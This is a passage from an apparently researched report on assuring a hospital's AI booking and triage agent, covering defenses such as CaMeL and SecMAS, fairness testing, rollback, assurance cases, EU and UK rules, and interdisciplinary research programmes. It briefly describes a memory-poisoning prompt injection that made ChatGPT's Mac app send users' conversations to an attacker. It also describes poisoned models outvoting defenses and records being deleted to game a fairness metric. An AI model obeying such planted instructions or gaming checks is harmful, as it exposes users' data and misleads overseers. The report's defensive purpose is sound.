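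SecMAS also needs the honest agents to reach the right answer largely independently of one another. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned six different models to their agents. If the hospital ran ten copies of one poisoned model, they could all agree on the wrong answer, and SecMAS would select it. The hospital would therefore have to check where the models came from, as well as pay to run ten agents for each message.

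CaMeL and SecMAS address different attacks, so a hospital could use both. Even together, they would leave much of the table of requirements untouched.

| Property | CaMeL | SecMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No protection if the quarantined model underrates halting English | Keeps any bias that most of the agents share |
| Privacy | Blocks transfers that the policy forbids, but does not stop membership inference | No protection, and more agents see each message |
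| Accountability | The program and labels help investigators reconstruct an action | The scores show which answer the manager chose |
| Interpretability | Staff can read the program's steps, but not the reasons for an urgency level | The scores show agreement, not reasons |
| Value alignment | Stops text in messages from adding steps, but carries out a badly chosen goal | Can outvote a few diverted agents, but not a goal they all share |

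These designs do the least for fairness. If the agent gives a patient Level 5 because she writes in halting English, the program will still run as planned, every policy check will pass, and ten similar agents may give her the same level.

### How long a fairness test takes

Before each release, the hospital has to test what the architecture can't guarantee. Suppose it wants to detect whether the agent wrongly flags 5% of non-urgent messages from fluent writers and 10% from patients who write in halting English. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). For two groups of equal size, the number of truly non-urgent messages needed from each is about

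*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.10, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

If patients who write in halting English send 120 non-urgent messages a month, the hospital needs more than three and a half months to collect 430. By then, monthly retraining will have replaced the version under test three times. Combining messages handled by different versions would give an average that might not describe any one version.

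Missed emergencies take even longer to compare. The same group sends only 50 urgent messages a month, so a test to distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 10% one would need nearly nine months. Using all 950 urgent messages from other patients as the comparison reduces the number needed from this group to about 290, which still takes almost six months to collect. If the hospital tested only 50 messages from each group, it would detect the difference roughly one time in six, so passing would be very weak evidence that the miss rates are similar.

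The hospital could instead keep a bank of past messages that clinicians have judged, with at least 430 urgent and 430 non-urgent messages from each group. Each new version could rank the whole bank before release, which might take minutes. But the bank would slowly go out of date as patients, illnesses and medical practice changed. The hospital would also have to keep it out of the training data and away from the supplier, who could otherwise prepare the agent for the test.

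Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. If the hospital tested a fresh sample every month at the 5% level, an agent that treated both groups equally would still have a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold that keeps the yearly risk near 5% would require about 760 messages per group each month instead of 430.

It may therefore be better to update the agent less often. The hospital could collect corrections monthly but release a new model only twice a year, when it has enough evidence. Urgent security fixes needn't wait for this schedule if engineers can make them in the reference monitor, for example by withdrawing a tool.

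### Release, rollback and retirement

A new version could first rank live messages without acting on them, while nurses continue to use the old ranking. If it meets the requirements, the hospital could let it make bookings in one clinic, then in the others. Releasing it in steps matters because tests in artificial settings can miss problems. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for capturing space debris. Tests on physical equipment revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation, and the robot's monitoring software detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced.

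The hospital should define the conditions under which its tests apply, and return work to nurses when those conditions no longer hold. Safety engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues recommend that agents detect when they have left this domain and switch to a safe fallback. A sudden increase in messages in a language missing from the test bank would be a reason for the hospital to return work to nurses.

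If the new version fails, the hospital must be able to restore everything that affected its behaviour, including the model, its written instructions, memory, tools and policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that shows why restoring the model alone may not help. An untrusted document or website could plant instructions in the app's memory, which then made it send the user's later conversations to an attacker. An older model reading the same memory could have followed the same instructions.

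Restoring an earlier version of the software also doesn't undo the changes the agent made to appointments. The hospital needs a list of everything the agent has done since the suspected failure began, and nurses to contact the affected patients. It should practise the recovery before an emergency, since an old version may no longer work with the current calendar.

When the hospital retires the agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials, transfer unfinished bookings to staff and dispose of copies of the model, which could still reveal training data. It should keep the logs needed to investigate harm that appears later. It also shouldn't train the next agent on the old one's decisions without checking them, because the new agent could inherit the same bias.

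### Why one certificate is not enough

A certificate usually records that someone tested a particular version of an agent, in a particular setting, against a particular standard. All three can become outdated as the agent changes. A certificate also can't cover five properties unless it includes separate evidence for each, because a proof that messages can't add steps to a program doesn't show who waits longest.

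An assurance case is more suitable. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. One claim in the hospital's case could be that version 7 meets the fairness requirement for missed emergencies. The evidence would be the results from the test bank and records showing that nobody had altered the bank. The case would also state its assumptions, such as that the messages in the bank resemble current ones and that the clinicians' judgements don't share the agent's bias. An auditor could then try to disprove each one.

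When the agent changes, staff can see which evidence no longer applies.

| Change | Evidence the hospital needs to renew |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Tests of fairness, explanations, value alignment and membership inference |
| A new note in memory | Checks on bookings that the note could affect |
| A new tool | Tests of permissions and of what information can leave the hospital |
| A new clinic | Any result that assumed the previous mix of patients |
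| A new underlying model from the supplier | Almost everything except tests of the reference monitor itself |

Other engineers already use such arguments. Farrell and colleagues describe safety cases for drones that inspect mines, and an underwater vehicle project that set out its argument in a standard diagram format called Goal Structuring Notation. Even so, Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem. Al-Refai and colleagues suggest that agents may eventually need graded certification like that in aviation, with stricter evidence where failure would do more harm. For the hospital, this could mean lighter checks on an agent that drafts replies than on one that cancels examinations. The people who write an assurance case may choose favourable evidence, so the hospital should pay someone independent to look for evidence against it.

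### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for logs, human oversight and security in "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, includes a rule for systems that continue to learn after release (European Commission, *Article 15*). Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This covers the hospital's feedback loop between low rankings and late replies. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they work, but it is less clear whether this wording covers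 an authorised clerk who poisons the training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems with Article 15.

None of these three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

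The hospital agent's status may depend on how its supplier describes it. Under the Omnibus, software intended only for efficiency or automation is not a "safety component", so a supplier might sell the agent as a booking tool. But the agent could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device or as an emergency patient triage system, which Annex III lists. A system in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, as Legal 500 explains. Monthly retraining makes it hard to judge whether the design has changed that much. The Act allows providers of systems that keep learning to describe planned changes in their initial assessment, and those changes do not count as a substantial modification. The hospital should therefore ask its supplier which changes the plan covers.

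The Omnibus makes fairness testing easier in one respect. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, subject to strict safeguards. A hospital could therefore have a legal basis for comparing groups where strictly necessary.

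Providers must also keep monitoring high-risk systems after release. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the European Commission no longer has to set a compulsory template for monitoring plans, but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles range from design to the disposal of data and models, and cover supply chains, testing, monitoring and human responsibility. ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later a European standard, EN 304 223.

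Following the ETSI standard could help the hospital organise its work, but it does not create a legal presumption that the agent complies with the AI Act. Only "harmonised" standards published in the EU's Official Journal create that presumption. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research lists only one such standard, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

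| Property | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 15 | UK code and ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Partly, through the rule on biased feedback loops; Article 10 on data covers more | Not a separate goal, though protection against poisoning helps |
| Privacy | Partly, through protection against attacks on confidentiality; data protection law covers most of it | Protects data and asks operators to tell users how they use it |
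| Accountability | Article 12 requires logs, and Article 14 requires human oversight | Covers logs, documentation and human responsibility |
| Interpretability | Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret the output | Asks developers to make outputs easy for people to assess |
| Value alignment | Overseers can override or stop the system, but no rule requires a good objective | Not a separate goal |

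Neither the AI Act nor the UK code specifies how large a gap between groups of patients is acceptable, or how many messages the hospital must test before it releases a new version.

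## What must each discipline contribute, and how is the work joined?

The hospital has to set its own limit on gaps between groups of patients, and no single profession can do this. It needs a lawyer to determine what it owes its patients and whether the law allows a given gap, and an engineer to measure the gap.

### What each discipline can answer

| Discipline | A question it can answer | What it hands to the others |
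|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How often does the agent make each kind of mistake, and for whom? | Error rates, with the uncertainty in each |
| Security and cryptography | Who could cause or hide a mistake on purpose, and what would they need? | A threat model, and protections such as signed logs |
| Formal methods | Does the design rule out a certain action in every case that fits the assumptions? | A proof or a counterexample, with the assumptions listed |
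| Law | What must the hospital do, and to whom does it answer? | Duties, deadlines and the evidence a court would expect |
| Social science | Who uses the portal, who avoids it, and how do staff work around it? | A description of the people affected and of daily practice |
| Philosophy | Which differences in treatment are unjustified, and why? | Definitions, with reasons that others can dispute |
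| Psychology and interface design | What do people notice, understand and do when they see the screen? | Alerts and explanations that have worked with real users |

An example from Jenkins and colleagues shows why one discipline's answer may not be enough. An agent prompts someone to stand up, either because it noticed a health risk in the person's vital signs or because it is enforcing an insurer's rules about behaviour. A machine-learning engineer who measured how often people stood up might get the same figure in both cases. Philosophers distinguish persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's judgement, from manipulation, which covertly undermines it. A psychologist can test whether users understood why the prompt appeared, and a lawyer can read the contract to see whether the insurer paid for it.

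### From a promise to a named person

Suppose the hospital's board decides that the agent must not disadvantage disabled patients. Engineers can't test that rule, because the board hasn't defined which patients it covers, what counts as a disadvantage or how large a disadvantage would violate it.

A lawyer can start with the hospital's existing legal duties. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments where their practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. The lawyer can therefore tell colleagues from the other disciplines that the hospital must look for such practices and change them, and that giving everybody the same service may not be enough.

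Social researchers can find those practices by interviewing patients and watching the booking staff. They might learn that the agent offers telephone calls to deaf patients, that people who type with difficulty send very short messages, and that some patients never told the hospital about a disability. Jenkins and colleagues warn against reducing vulnerability to membership of a marginalised group, since a person's situation can also make them vulnerable. For instance, a broken wrist may make typing difficult for six weeks. The social researchers hand over a description of each group, such as "patients who can't use a telephone, whether or not their record says so".

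The next step is to choose a measure. An engineer might propose the share of urgent patients who get an appointment within two days. Suppose 200 patients recorded as unable to use a telephone send urgent messages in one year, and the agent offers 180 of them an appointment in time. It does the same for 1,620 of 1,800 other patients. Both shares are 90%, so this measure shows no disadvantage. But 60 of the 180 offers are for telephone appointments. If the hospital counts only appointments the patient can use, the share for this group is 120/200, or 60%, and the gap is 30 percentage points.

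A philosopher can explain that the second measure fits the duty better because identical treatment doesn't benefit people who can't use it. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) calls such a choice a normative judgement, so the hospital leaves it to clinicians and a panel of disabled patients. Suppose they choose the second measure and set a limit of 5 points.

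A security engineer then looks for ways to meet the limit without helping anyone. A supplier whose payment depends on the result could delete the "cannot use a telephone" entry from the records of the 60 patients who were offered calls. The software would then count those calls as usable and move the patients into the other group. The measured gap would become

1,680/1,860 − 120/140 = 90.3% − 85.7% = 4.6 points.

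The agent would pass, and 60 patients would still be waiting for calls they can't take. The security engineer describes this attack and proposes a remedy, which is to log every change to the entry and compare the records with a signed earlier copy.

The test needs several parts. One rule can cover every booking *b*:

if the patient in *b* cannot use a telephone, then *b* is not a telephone call.

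Specialists in formal methods can try to prove that the reference monitor enforces this rule. The proof would assume that the records are correct, so testers should also send invented messages from patients who mention that they are deaf but whose records don't show it. If the agent missed the remark one time in ten, 30 messages would have a 96% chance of exposing the fault (1 − 0.9³⁰). Staff could also write to a sample of real patients to ask whether they could use their appointments.

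Finally, the hospital makes the head of outpatient booking responsible for acting on a failure. If the gap exceeds 5 points or a test message fails, she must return the affected bookings to her staff the same day. An interface designer would give her a list of patients who need a new appointment, because she can't tell from a percentage whom to contact. A psychologist could watch her use the list during a busy shift.

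| Missing step | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Managers may drop the requirement when it conflicts with the waiting-time target |
| Description of who is affected | Engineers measure speed and find no gap |
| Chosen measure | Each team picks its own, and all of them can report success |
| Attack scenario | Sixty deleted entries hide a gap of 30 points |
| Test | The hospital learns of the fault only if a patient complains |
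| Named person | The alert goes to a shared inbox, and the agent keeps booking calls |

The work can also return to an earlier step. If the hospital introduces video appointments, somebody has to ask deaf patients whether they can use them before the engineers count those appointments. Jenkins and colleagues note that documentation easily becomes outdated as software changes. The team should therefore date each hand-over and list the changes that would require repeating it.

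### Three research programmes

*Lancaster's Security Institute to lead £3M research node to examine cybersecurity* announced a project on the security of autonomous systems, led by Lancaster University with Cranfield University as partner and funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. Neeraj Suri, who led the project, gave the example of a driverless car that runs a red light after someone jams its satellite navigation. He said a good response would have to balance technical decisions, human behaviour, ethics and law.

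The node, TAS-S, recruited for that task. It lists staff in security, machine learning, formal verification, law, sociology, philosophy and behavioural science, which covers nearly everything in the first table. The project had three strands, on the "usage", "operations" and "user" environments of autonomous systems. The user strand contains the law, ethics and social research. In the published plan, several engineers work on both usage and operations, but nobody from the user strand is listed in either of the other two.

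The final report by TAS-S (2024) lists 34 people and 62 publications, with 219 citations. Engineers developed navigation methods for aircraft that lose satellite signals over cities. Others extended the proof tools for TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, so that the tools can automatically prove statements about real numbers, which engineers need for quantities that change continuously. The node also contributed to ISO 39003, a standard on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles. Three engineers and three members of the user strand published a paper on an online demonstration of how to encode social and ethical values in navigation. This was the node's closest work to Suri's example, though it is still far from a tested car.

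These are the node's own figures, and eight of the 25 works in the report's overview were still under review, submitted or in progress. However, outside reviewers accepted papers, a standards body published the standard, and investors put 3 million into a spin-out company, Mindgard. None of these decisions measures whether any vehicle or drone became harder to attack.

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) was a much larger network. It began in September 2022 with 26 founding members, and ELLIS Unimore's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members* reports its later growth. PAL Robotics, a partner, puts ELSA's funding at 7.4 million, presumably euros. ELSA's research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), puts threat modelling first, because researchers can't properly define robustness or privacy until they have stated the threat. It also calls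 for research on trade-offs and impossible goals, so that developers don't make false promises.

The agenda calls ethics, law and human-factors research "indispensable", but it puts the ethical and legal work mainly under one of its grand challenges, human agency and oversight. The other two cover technical robustness and private collaborative learning. This resembles the separation in the UK node, but ELSA had a practical way to connect its parts. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, ELSA's report to the EU, datasets and metrics for all six of its use cases, which include health, robotics and autonomous driving, had been published on a common platform by February 2024. Researchers on human oversight also held workshops and interviews to identify the social practices and technical assumptions behind AI certification.

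Angelov (2026), one of the network's leaders, who had also worked on the UK node, reports in the presentation *ELSA* that the network had produced more than 200 publications and 60 software tools by April 2026. One paper he lists combines two of this report's concerns by giving mathematical guarantees for explanations of image classifiers. The network's policy work included an expert study on implementing the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act.

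The European Commission extended ELSA by a year, to 31 August 2026. CVC's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025) attributes the extension to the network's "high-impact results". The funder's decision counts for more than a self-assessment, but CVC is a founding member of ELSA, and ELSA had asked for the extra year in its own report.

TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, ran a smaller programme, the SecInt Doctoral College, from 2020 to 2024. *Doctoral College for Secure and Intelligent Human-Centric Digital Technologies* gives the college's research fields as security and privacy, machine learning, and formal methods. Doctoral students also received training in ethics and could take internships abroad. The college lists research on contact-tracing apps, personal medical devices and the safety of moving robots.

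| | UK node | ELSA | SecInt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplines | Engineering, formal methods, law, sociology, philosophy, behavioural science | Mostly machine learning, with privacy, security, ethics and law | Security and privacy, machine learning, formal methods |
| Where they meet | Within one project, mostly in separate strands | In shared use cases and benchmarks | In the training of individual students |
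| Funding | £3 million | 7.4 million | No figure in its description |
| Promise | Security that combines technical and social knowledge | A European centre for secure and safe AI | Scientific foundations for secure, intelligent technology |
| Reported results | 62 publications, input to a standard, a joint demonstration | Over 200 publications, over 60 tools, a benchmark platform | Research highlights, without totals |

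The totals can't show which structure works best, because the programmes differ in size, length and purpose. A SecInt graduate might be very good at finding the deleted records or proving the booking rule, but someone else would probably have to discover that deaf patients were getting telephone calls. The UK node had people who could do both, but its plan didn't require the engineers to wait for the social researchers' findings.

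### The Valencia exercise

To identify what researchers should study next, Jenkins and colleagues held a horizon-scanning exercise, a structured discussion of possible future problems, at the Universitat Politècnica de València from 11 to 13 March 2026. Thirty experts from academia, industry and government worked in three fixed groups. They discussed future uses of agents and their risks on the first day, obstacles to dealing with those risks on the second, and research and policy on the third. Each day they wrote down ideas alone, compared them in groups of four or five and sorted them into clusters. Facilitators then summarized the results for the next day.

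The published account has four themes:

- responsibility, law and governance
- consent, data and context
- human oversight, personalisation and vulnerability
- transparency, resilience and recovery from failure

Jenkins and colleagues conclude that ideas such as consent, traceability and certification were made for predictable systems with clear boundaries, whose actions people can attribute to someone. They say these ideas need "reconceptualisation rather than refinement" for agents.

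The case is strong for certification, because an agent can change the day after its test, but weaker for the other concepts. The experts disagreed about whether to replace contextual integrity, and the hospital could protect its deaf patients with an existing legal duty, a signed record and a named manager.

The method also has limits. The organisers chose whom to invite, and patients and nurses might have raised different problems. The opening presentation used one agent, OpenClaw, as its example, which may have influenced what people thought of. An idea that dropped out of the first day's summary had less chance of returning later. Jenkins and colleagues don't report how many experts supported each conclusion, and they used a language model to help summarise the notes and cluster the themes. This kind of exercise is useful for finding questions, but it can't show how common a problem is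 or which one should be funded first.

### What experts rank, and what they leave out

O'Brien and colleagues did try to set priorities. For O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, 53 of 515 invited researchers rated topics from a list of 105, choosing only areas they knew. They scored importance and tractability from 1 to 5. A topic was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The topic's "promise" was

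promise = average importance × average tractability.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked 76 topics and excluded the other 29 because too few people had rated them.

| Property | Place among the 76 ranked topics |
|---|---|
| Fairness | No rank; all six topics excluded |
| Privacy | No rank; all five topics excluded |
| Accountability | No rank; all four topics excluded |
| Interpretability | Validating and applying methods 13th, explainability 40th, feature and circuit analysis 60th |
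| Value alignment | Managing conflicts between values 10th, pluralistic alignment 19th, justifying value choices 37th |

The exclusions mean only that hardly any experts rated fairness or privacy, not that they considered these topics unimportant. Of the 43 people who gave their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science and 7% in policy or governance. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left privacy and fairness underrepresented. They also deliberately excluded governance and social research from the list.

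The definition of importance also works against fairness. The hospital example would fall below the threshold even if all 60 patients died, although the same fault in a widely sold agent could cause enough harm to exceed it.

The ranks are unstable because so few people gave ratings. Four people rated the topic of conflicts between values, with averages of 4.5 for importance and 4 for tractability, so its promise was 18. If one of them had scored its importance a point lower, its promise would have been 17 and it would have fallen from 10th to joint 14th. A funder could use the survey to find topics worth a closer look, but not to choose between topics with similar ranks.

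In security engineering, access control and interface hardening scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. Formal verification ranked 54th. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that work like access control and interface hardening needs larger, multi-year programmes. A funder that supported only the top-ranked work might therefore pay for tests that expose an agent's faults but neglect the controls that would contain them.

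### Researchers who rarely work together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442. Of these, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They limited the co-author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

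They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the arithmetic explains it. For each link between the communities, 73.5% implies 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety, and 68.2% implies 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 links within ethics. The overall share is then

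(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

This match suggests that the calculation leaves out every link to the 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, who had used both kinds of keyword. The divide is therefore real among specialists, who would stay within their own community only about half the time if they chose partners at random, but the calculation is much weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

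The links between the communities also depend on few people. 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one community rose from 83.1% to 89.7%. But co-authorship is only one way to exchange ideas, and a count of conference papers leaves out lawyers and clinicians who publish elsewhere.

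Roytburg and Miller suggest two arguments that may keep the communities apart. Some ethics researchers say that attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that demands for "justice" are too vague to build into a system. The hospital's hand-over partly addresses the engineers' objection by turning a vague demand into a rule that software can check, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money.

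A deeper explanation, from Dean and colleagues, is that the fields define a good system differently. Researchers in AI safety might want the hospital agent to learn patients' preferences from their behaviour. Researchers in fair machine learning would ask how it distributes appointments, and control engineers would ask whether it stays within known limits when people behave unpredictably. All could say that the agent should "serve patients well" and then build different things. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cybersecurity*, Abbas, Michael and colleagues (2023) report a related gap, based on six workshops with people from universities, industry, government and charities. One of their main findings was a lack of "intellectual heuristics", or rules of thumb, for bringing the social and technical parts together.

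### Working conditions for joint research

A shared threat model would give the disciplines a document they all have to agree on. In the hospital, the security engineer would describe how someone could delete the telephone entries, the social researcher would add which patients would suffer, and the lawyer would add which duty the hospital would breach. ELSA's agenda supports starting with this model, before anyone claims that a system is robust or private.

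A shared test system would let the disciplines check each other's assumptions. ELSA's platform shows that a large network can share data and metrics, but a dataset can't show how a tired receptionist responds to an alert. The hospital could build a copy of its portal with invented patients. Security engineers could tamper with the records while psychologists observed whether the booking staff noticed, and disabled patients could try to make appointments.

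The disciplines also need joint authority over requirements. The UK node employed social scientists, but that doesn't guarantee that their findings change a design. The hospital could require the patient panel, the lawyer and the engineers to agree before anyone changes the 5-point limit or the definition of a usable appointment. The board would settle any disagreement. Jenkins and colleagues similarly want developers to state which idea of fairness a system uses, who has the authority to define it and how others can challenge it.

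Funders could also pay for more people who work across fields, with contracts long enough to learn another field's vocabulary, because many of the current links between fields depend on a few authors. They could repeat the expert survey with a lower threshold for harm and enough raters for fairness, privacy and accountability.

The evidence for these conditions comes from programme reports, expert opinion and publication records, so it can't prove that they make systems safer. A funder could test them directly by giving the same requirement to 20 teams. Half the teams would work in separate strands, and the other half would work with a shared threat model, test system and authority. The funder could pay outsiders to plant the same faults in every team's agent and count how many each team caught before a patient would have lost an appointment.
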